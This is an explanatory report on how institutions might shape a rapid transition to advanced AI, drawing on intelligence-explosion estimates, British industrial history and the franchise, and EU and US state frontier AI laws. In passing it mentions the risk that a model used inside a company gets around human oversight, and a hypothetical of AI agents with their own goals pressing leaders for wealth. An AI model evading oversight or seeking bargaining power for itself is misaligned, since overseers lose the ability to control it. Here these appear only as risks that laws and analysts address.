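# How Law and Institutions Shape the Outcome of a Rapid Transition to Advanced AI

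## Rapid transitions and the ways institutions affect them

In a rapid transition to advanced AI, AI systems would go from assisting people to doing most economically important work, including research, within a few years (the transition period). Nobody knows whether the change will come that fast. If it does, it will happen under courts, parliaments, regulators and property rules designed for slower change. These institutions may determine who holds power afterwards, who shares the gains and which mistakes people can still undo.

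Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It need not resemble a human mind or outdo one at everything. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results from AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress may instead slow if each new idea is harder to find than the last. An institution is a lasting set of rules, together with the bodies and habits that make people follow them, such as courts, property or elections. A statute that is neither enforced nor habitually obeyed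 is therefore not an institution.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI research labour could produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. To illustrate this pace, they imagine everything that people discovered, invented and founded between 1925 and 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the colonial empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations,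 later wrote that if the participants had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

Their case that something like this could happen rests on a comparison of growth rates, using figures from early 2025. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The number of AI "researchers" of fixed quality could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold a year and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. That is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. It has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI systems supply about as much research effort as people do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

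Making a century's progress in a decade takes far more than ten times the effort, because research has diminishing returns. Easy discoveries are made first, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the required rise in total research effort at 600-fold over ten years, or nearly one doubling a year. The paper's conservative scenario begins when AI research effort matches human effort. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by then and that AI systems do not speed up their own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in this scenario, which compounds to about ten-million-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, to allow for laboratory equipment, drug trials and other work that thinking alone cannot speed up. The projected growth is still about a thousand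 times greater than this higher requirement.

The argument is weaker in its premises than in its multiplication. It depends on AI effort reaching parity with human effort, which the authors expect within two decades and perhaps well within one. It also depends on the extra factor of ten for physical bottlenecks, which is assumed, not measured. The authors respond that the average pace across fields matters more than the pace of the slowest. Even if medicine stood still, the decade could hold a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. They also expect abundant AI labour to design much better experiments. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that developers keep scaling and nobody agrees to slow down.

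They claim only a roughly even chance that AI could keep improving itself without additional hardware. Cunningham and colleagues state the exact condition for this in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Let *a* be the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, *b* the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and *c* the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. With no growth in staff or hardware, progress accelerates by itself only if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. In older industries, people do the research, so only *a* applies, and its value has been well below 1. It is not yet known how much *b* × *c* adds when AI contributes to the research.

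### The pacing problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid technological progress can cause trouble because human thought, negotiation and official timetables do not speed up with it. If all of history ran ten times faster, people included, the same events would simply happen sooner. Speeding up technology alone would be like keeping it at its ordinary pace while everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

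The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. If a technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, it would go through thirty years' worth of change while a legislature spent three years passing a statute. That is like starting to draft an internet law in 1995 and passing it in 2025. To limit the change to the usual three years' worth, the legislature would have to pass the statute in under four months.

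Small fixed delays also matter more as change speeds up. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the notice rule as a possible reason for the delay. If change were ten times faster, 15 days' notice would span five months of change at today's pace, and the wait of almost a month would span almost ten. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers a more extreme case. If world output doubled in a single year, growth would be about 30 times faster than now, and a three-year statute would span about ninety years of change at today's pace. Forethought judges that current methods of governance "can barely keep up" even now.

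### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in AI laboratories does not mean fast change outside them. AI methods must be invented, turned into products, adopted and spread through society, and each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The figure is old, but there is still a difference between trying a tool and working with it. Some slowness is also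 prudent, because a tool can look accurate in testing and then fail in use, as when the software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases.

All of this can hold even if AI progress continues. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that even self-improving AI would face external limits that no improvement to its technical design can remove. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and companies can intervene at many points.

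This account is persuasive about jobs and output, but it explains less elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) grant in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They propose countering misuse with resilience, meaning defences spread across society, and complain that a sclerotic US federal government has invested too little in it. AI companies are another exception, since they can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it.

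Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet among shifts that societies eventually absorbed into new institutions. But printing took decades to govern, and industrialisation came in waves over two centuries. The list is good evidence that institutions adapt when they have decades or more, but whether they will have that long with AI is disputed. Makrehchi proposes a test: if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and if change overwhelms them within months, it probably is not.

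### The pace in late 2026

Progress has sped up inside at least one leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that it had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR's wider update later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that capabilities were getting harder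 to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work there than benchmark trends imply. The doubling is also not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate was 9 per cent and rising, though it predates METR's findings. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification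 can begin before any acceleration shows, so visible speed is not a reliable sign either way. At the doubled pace, a three-year statute would span six years' worth of AI progress, well short of thirty, and the doubling concerns one company's models on tasks that are easy to check.

### Five channels

Institutions change the outcome of a technological transition through incentives, information, commitment, distribution and error correction. All five also operate in ordinary times, but a rapid transition strains each one differently.

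Incentives are the most familiar way institutions affect a rapid transition. A company that can leave the cost of accidents to its workers or customers will spend too little on safety, and a careful rival will lose business to it. In American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation, companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the costs, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A penalty deters a company only if it comes soon enough to matter, so a lawsuit that takes five years is a weak threat to a firm that expects to win or lose its market in two.

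Rules also determine who knows what. Labels and certificates, for example, let shoppers tell a safe product from a dangerous one that looks identical. During a fast transition, knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a few companies hold most of it. Anthropic published its own figure for its speed-up, 1.7 times, before METR's report appeared. METR could examine the internal data because Anthropic invited it to, and Infobae reports that Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

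Commitment means making a promise that others can rely on. A homebuyer who pledges the house as security can borrow on better terms, because a court will let the lender take the house if she stops paying. Rapid change makes such promises more valuable but harder to make, since a party that is weak today may dominate in two years and have little reason to keep its word. Forethought proposes that nations promise early on not to use powerful AI against one another's sovereignty, but rightly lists this idea under "dubiously enforceable promises".

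The fourth channel, distribution, works through the rules that assign gains and losses. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits the whole farm, while under equal inheritance all the children share it. Makrehchi argues that in upheavals like industrialisation, bargaining power, wages and market concentration shape outcomes more than the technology does. If the gains from AI arrive within a few years, they will be distributed under the property, tax and wage-bargaining rules in force at the time. Anyone who wants to change those rules afterwards will have to overcome opposition from people who became rich under them.

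Error correction lets a society recover from its mistakes. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Error correction works only if the error comes to light, someone has the power to change course, and the damage is still reversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that institutional learning by trial and error, which has worked over human lifetimes, will be too slow, and that some decisions during the transition will allow no second attempt.

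### What governance must provide

From the ways in which these channels can fail follows a list of what governance must provide in a transition.

1. Knowledge of what is happening. Officials and the public need current facts about what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong, including inside the companies that build them.
2. Authority to act in time. Incentives and error correction both need someone with the legal power to impose a cost, change a rule or stop a deployment before events have settled the matter.
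3. Limits on that authority. A power quick enough for an emergency is also useful to an officeholder who wants to escape the voters. Kapoor and Narayanan object to emergency declarations and executive orders on this ground: they bypass the procedures that hold restrictions on liberty to democratic account.
4. Responsibility for harm. When an AI system injures someone, an identifiable person or company must answer for it, or nobody has enough reason to prevent the next injury.
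5. Believable promises. Rival companies and states will hold back, share or disarm only if they can trust the others to do the same after the balance of power has shifted.
6. A share of the gains for all. People who expect to lose their income and get nothing in return have good reason to resist the change, and once they have lost their bargaining power they may be unable to.
7. The ability to undo mistakes. Some rules and some deployments will be wrong, and people need a way to reverse them before they become permanent.

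The list is a standard for judging particular laws, agreements and proposals, any of which can meet one item at the expense of another. If an authority can act within days, a court or legislature will find it hard to check its actions that quickly. A promise is believable because it is hard to take back, which also makes a mistaken promise hard to undo. How much each item matters depends on the pace of the transition. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread gradually, legislatures can meet most of the list by ordinary means as problems appear. At ten times the usual speed, the authority and its limits would have to be in law before the transition begins, because a statute that takes three years to pass would come too late.

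## Industrial Britain: law and the division of gains

Britain industrialised between about 1780 and 1900, and no earlier transition of that size is as well documented. Industrialisation began under laws that a Parliament of landowners had written for a farming country. By 1900 most men had the vote, trade unions were legal and children went to school at public expense. Wages had also caught up with output, after decades in which they barely rose. Economists still disagree about how much the laws contributed to the rise in wages.

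### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described a country where output was soaring but the workers who produced it stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after Engels and compared the growth of output and wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, while the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy, rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

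Nobody compiled national accounts at the time, so these figures are reconstructions. Allen took output from estimates by Nicholas Crafts, Knick Harley and Charles Feinstein. For wages he used Feinstein's series of manual workers' earnings, adjusted it for the cost of living, and added 14 per cent to include the salaried and self-employed. He then multiplied the average wage by the number of workers, and the average rent by the acreage under cultivation, and counted the rest of national income as profit. He estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40. Because profit is calculated as a remainder, any error in the wage or output figures also affects the profit figure.

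Historians have disputed the wage figures for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein's 1998 series shows a much smaller gain. For 1780 to 1840, Feinstein estimates a rise of 12 per cent, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5 per cent. Clark's estimate is higher largely because he uses a new index of consumer prices. Allen replies that wage growth still pauses when Clark's index is used, though the pause is milder.

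Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, makes a more damaging criticism. He first corrects the figure for growth in output per worker from 46 per cent to 39. He then points out that labour's share of national income depends on how much cloth a mill owner must sell to pay a weaver's wage, whereas Allen, for lack of data, had used how much food and rent the wage pays for. Cloth was getting cheaper much faster than food, so the owner could have to sell a good deal more cloth to pay a wage that bought little more bread.

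Crafts finds that wages, adjusted using a price index for everything Britain produced, rose by 39.8 per cent between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker (43.9 per cent), so labour's share of income hardly changed. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8 per cent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860. Foreign customers probably also received part of the gain, since the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840.

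Even after this correction, the pause in living standards remains, since what workers could buy rose by only 27.1 per cent in those seventy years. But the claim that capitalists grew rich at the workers' expense looks much weaker. There was also less to share than one might expect from the famous inventions. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year before 1830, while the population grew rapidly. Crafts estimates that the same population growth in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

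National averages hide the losses of handloom weavers. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving, which people still did at home on handlooms. Power looms then began to mechanise weaving too. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts a handloom weaver's weekly pay at 240 old pence in 1806 and 99 in 1820, while cotton factory hands went on earning about 120. The number of handloom weavers still rose to 240,000, because power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people by 1820 and no other trade was booming. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the Commons that machines did not reduce the need for workers, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* explaining that he had changed his mind.

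### Whom the laws favoured

Parliament knew about the weavers from repeated committee investigations, and Ricardo sat on the committee that dealt with poor relief. Parliament also had the authority to act, but in 1808 the Commons rejected a minimum wage bill for cotton weavers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the political system existed largely to protect property.

The law of property gave the output of a machine to its owner. A family could earn more by keeping a small spinning jenny at home, but the larger patented machines stood in factories, where the owner decided who worked at them and on what terms. Parliament also passed thousands of enclosure acts, which turned open fields and commons into private holdings. The acts favoured landowners over cottagers who had grazed animals or gathered fuel on the common. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that enclosure made it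 harder for ruined weavers to return to farming. Allen rejects Marx's stronger claim that enclosure drove workers off the land, and notes that the poor law paid men to stay in the villages.

Labour law favoured employers more openly. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together for higher wages or shorter hours. The 1800 act also forbade employers to combine, but magistrates almost never enforced that part. Parliament repealed the ban in 1824, then responded to the strikes that followed with a new act in 1825, which included vague offences such as "molestation" and "obstruction" that courts could use against strikers. Unions got secure legal status only in 1871 and the right to picket peacefully in 1875. Until 1875, a worker who broke his contract could go to prison, while an employer who did the same faced only a civil claim.

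The Factory Acts were the main early laws that favored workers. An act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited older children to twelve hours a day, but it provided no inspectors, and mill owners widely ignored it. The act of 1833 cut the hours of children under thirteen in most textile mills to 48 a week and appointed four inspectors. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, which often shortened men's workday too, because many mills could not run without the women and teenagers.

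Parliament extended the vote in stages. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of voters to 813,000 in a population of about 24 million, mostly by adding middle-class men with property. Two years later the new Parliament passed a harsher poor law, built around the workhouse. The act of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. A third act doubled the electorate in 1884.

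### The vote as a commitment device

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich gave the vote to people who would then tax them in order to prevent a revolt. The rich could promise to share their wealth, but the poor would doubt a promise that could be broken once the danger passed. The vote served as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise believable by making it hard or impossible to break later, because it let the poor set taxes themselves.

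An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Eight poor people earn £10 a year each and two rich people earn £110 each. The rich hold power and charge no tax. In some years the poor are organised well enough to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys 60 per cent of the economy, so total income falls from £300 a year to £120. The eight poor divide this among themselves and get £15 each every year from then on, while the rich get nothing.

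To prevent this, the rich can offer to pay. Suppose they can tax income at up to 50 per cent, because above that rate everyone would move their assets into work the state cannot tax. A 50 per cent tax raises £150, which the state hands back as £15 for each of the ten. A poor person keeps £5 of his earnings and receives £15, so he has £20. As long as the payments continue, this is better than the £15 he would get from a revolt.

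But in a quiet year the rich have no reason to pay, and the poor go back to £10. If the poor have a chance to revolt in one year out of five, a poor person who accepts the offer can expect £20 now and an average of £12 a year afterwards. The last column below adds up all the years, assuming that people value £1 next year as much as 90p today.

| What the poor choose | This year | Average later year | Value today |
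|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | £15 | £15 | £150 |
| Payments only while the threat lasts | £20 | £12 | £128 |
| The vote | £20 | £20 | £200 |

The poor would therefore refuse the payments and revolt. If they have the vote, they are the majority of voters and keep the tax at 50 per cent in quiet years too. Each rich person then has £70 a year, much less than £110 but better than nothing.

The rich can keep power more easily if the poor threaten them often. If the chance to revolt came every second year, the payments would be worth £155 to a poor person, enough to prevent a revolt without any reform. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got a welfare state before real democracy. Lesser concessions can also work where the rich can easily make their promises believable. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization,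 and Trade Policy* describes research arguing that the British and Prussian elites used trade policy in this way to put off democracy.

The model has a weakness. With the same numbers, a payment now would be worth about £174 in total to the poor if they expected to get the vote at the next threat, and they would accept it. The rich would then do better to postpone reform. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that concerns the proposition on when the rich give up power. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, treats democratisation as a matter of degree, which suits Britain's gradual reforms better.

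There is good historical evidence that the elite extended the vote to prevent revolution. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Farm labourers had rioted across the south of England the year before, and riots in Hyde Park preceded the act of 1867. Acemoglu and Robinson also test other explanations. If new ideas about justice had persuaded the elite, it is hard to see why the same ideas took so much longer to work in Germany and Sweden. If Disraeli's Conservatives had wanted to win votes in 1867, they would probably have favoured the counties, where they were strong. Instead, they expanded the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, and lost the next election.

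The formal model explains the act of 1832 less well. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters has no value as a commitment, and the act left them a minority. Grey may have given the middle class the vote to keep it from joining a revolt, but explaining this requires a model with three classes.

Redistribution followed the later acts, but slowly. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Health and unemployment insurance and state pensions came only under the Liberal government of 1906 to 1914, some forty years after working men became the majority of urban voters.

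### Why Marx's prediction failed

Marx expected industrial capitalism to push wages down and concentrate wealth and power until the system collapsed. It did not collapse in Britain, and in *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib credit liberal institutions, meaning markets under democratic government. They argue that Marx identified real dangers but projected them forward without asking how people would respond, and they think similar predictions about AI make the same mistake. Nobody could have foreseen the details, but property rights and free contracts produced growth, democratic governments built the welfare state, and competition wore down early fortunes. Rockefeller and Carnegie, for example, once dominated American oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

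This account gives too little weight to the order of events. When Britain's transition began, it had markets but not democracy, and Parliament soon made unions a crime. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, democracy came because the rich feared a revolution. In that case, fear of the revolution Marx predicted helped prevent it. Liberal institutions deserve credit because they could be changed without a civil war, but people still had to force the changes.

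Acemoglu and Johnson treat that struggle as central. In their view, workers gain from new machines when two conditions are met: the technology creates new tasks for people, or at least enough extra hiring elsewhere, and workers have the power to claim a share of the proceeds. Neither condition held for the weavers. New tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread after about 1850, and workers gained political and union rights in the same century.

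The timing supports the part of the argument about new tasks better than the part about workers' power. By 1850, on Crafts's figures, real wages had almost caught up with output per worker, having risen by 49 per cent since 1770 against 54 per cent for output. The second Reform Act came in 1867 and unions gained secure legal status in 1871, so votes and strong unions cannot have started the rise in wages. They more plausibly explain later gains, including free schools and pensions.

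Allen explains the turn without any change in law. In his model, workers and capital are hard to substitute for one another because each new industrial job needs its own equipment, housing and city streets. When inventions made labour more productive after 1800, the demand for capital rose, and so did profits. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, so higher profits meant more investment. By the middle of the century capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity. The model reproduces the timing of the turn without having the date built in. When Allen removes population growth from the model, the pause in wage growth disappears.

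That is a success, but the model contains no unions, elections or factory inspectors, so it cannot show what effect they had. It also assumes the property law that let owners keep and reinvest their profits. And it was built to explain a large fall in labour's share that, according to Crafts, never happened. Investment and new kinds of work are still the most likely cause of the rise in wages after 1840. Changes in the law more directly explain shorter hours, schooling and insurance against sickness and unemployment.

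### Two generations, and a continuing need for workers

The pause lasted about sixty years, longer than most working lives, so many people who endured the hardship died before the gains arrived. Parliament passed its first Factory Act in 1802 but took 31 years to appoint inspectors. It took 72 years to go from banning unions to giving them secure legal status. If events had moved ten times faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible with AI, reformers would have needed to win factory inspectors in about three years and secure legal status for unions in about seven to keep up as well as they did.

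Crafts thinks Britain is a poor precedent for AI because its productivity grew so slowly. Before 1830, steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is a good reason not to base wage forecasts on the British figures. But even this slow transition cut handloom weavers' pay by more than half in fourteen years. A fast one could do the same to many trades at once, though it would also produce far more wealth to compensate the workers.

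The greater difference is that British industry always depended on workers. In Allen's model, wages recover because additional capital makes each worker more valuable. If a machine can replace the worker entirely, further investment may not have that effect. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, concludes that workers will need political and bargaining power to get their share of the gains from AI. In Britain, however, much of workers' power came from their ability to stop a mill by striking.

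A similar problem affects the commitment model, in which the rich share power only because the poor can threaten them. Goldstein and Salib consider whether that threat could vanish in the far future, and reply that new technology might give ordinary people powerful weapons, and that AI agents with their own goals might press leaders for a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because the first would make everyone less safe and the second would give the bargaining power to the AI agents. People who already have the vote are better placed, but the model simply assumes that nobody can take it away. We cannot learn from British history whether that assumption would hold under a government that no longer needed its people's work, because Britain never had such a government.

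## Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States

AI laws need enforcement to work, just as Britain's early Factory Acts did little until Parliament appointed inspectors. The technology may also have changed by the time a law applies. The European Union passed one long statute that officials can adjust later. In the United States, three states passed shorter laws requiring AI companies to disclose how they handle risk, while Congress argued about whether to override them. Much of this legislation concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify them by revenue and by the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

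### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their purpose. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A company that sold a high-risk system would have to assess its risks, document how it worked and make sure a person could oversee it.

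This scheme works only if someone can say what a system is for. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can summarise a contract, screen job applicants or write malware, and its developer does not know in advance how customers will use it. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for such models. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle the details later. The European Parliament proposed specific duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough, and negotiators reached a compromise only in December.

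Under the compromise, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on new models began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

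The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can change this threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose one.

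Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, harmless models cross it, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model can stay below it. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in mid-2026, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

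The Act also relies on codes of practice, which explain how developers can meet its requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the first code with comments from developers, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Experts can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a statute, but the companies have a say in writing it and can still decline to sign.

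The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, were due to begin in August 2026, but they depended on technical standards that the European standards bodies had not finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

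The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, compared with 39 for the original Act. The EU can therefore correct a mistake quickly when the change is narrow and industry wants it. It is less clear whether the EU could tighten a rule as fast. Because of the delay, the high-risk duties will begin 79 months after the Commission first proposed them, even though the rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, are already enforceable.

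### Three state laws

California was the first state to regulate frontier developers, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. All three laws apply to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but most of the duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

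These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, an Illinois framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the company's defences against model theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company might get around human oversight. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

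| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | Once | Every year |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The New York audit is due when a company first becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois adds two smaller duties in January 2027. Developers must file a statement about who owns and runs them, and they must not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk.

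The states deal with a fast-moving technology by making each company write its own safety rules and keep them current. Legislatures then don't have to guess which tests will be useful in two years, but a company can set itself easy rules. The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, so a company with weak rules could still pass. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair while nobody agrees on what a good audit should measure, but without an outside check the public would have to rely on the company's own account.

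Of the things governance must provide, the three laws contribute most to knowledge of what is happening and much less to authority to act in time. A state can sue a company that breaks the rules, but none of them creates an emergency power to halt a dangerous model.

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means nearly every major developer in the world. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have roughly 20 per cent of the American population but 40 per cent of the AI market, WTOP News reports. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Mondaq.

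### From proposal to first enforceable duty

The table below counts the months from a law's proposal to the first duty that authorities could enforce with a penalty. The EU count ends in August 2025, when fines took effect for certain practices the Act had banned since February. The New York count ends when developers must start registering, which WXXI News reported in October would be in November 2026.

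| Law | Proposed | First enforceable duty | Months | Leading models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | GPT-4, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra |

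The main transparency duties in California's SB 53 took even less than 12 months, because State Senator Scott Wiener added them to his bill only in July 2025. He could move quickly because the legislature had already debated a stricter bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The EU had to agree on a law for 27 countries that covers areas ranging from toys to policing. If technology advanced ten times faster, even California's 12 months would bring ten years' worth of change at today's pace, so a law that officials could not adapt would soon be out of date.

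### Attempts to override the states

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. Republican leaders in Congress first tried to attach a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. In November, President Trump and House Republicans tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but this also failed.

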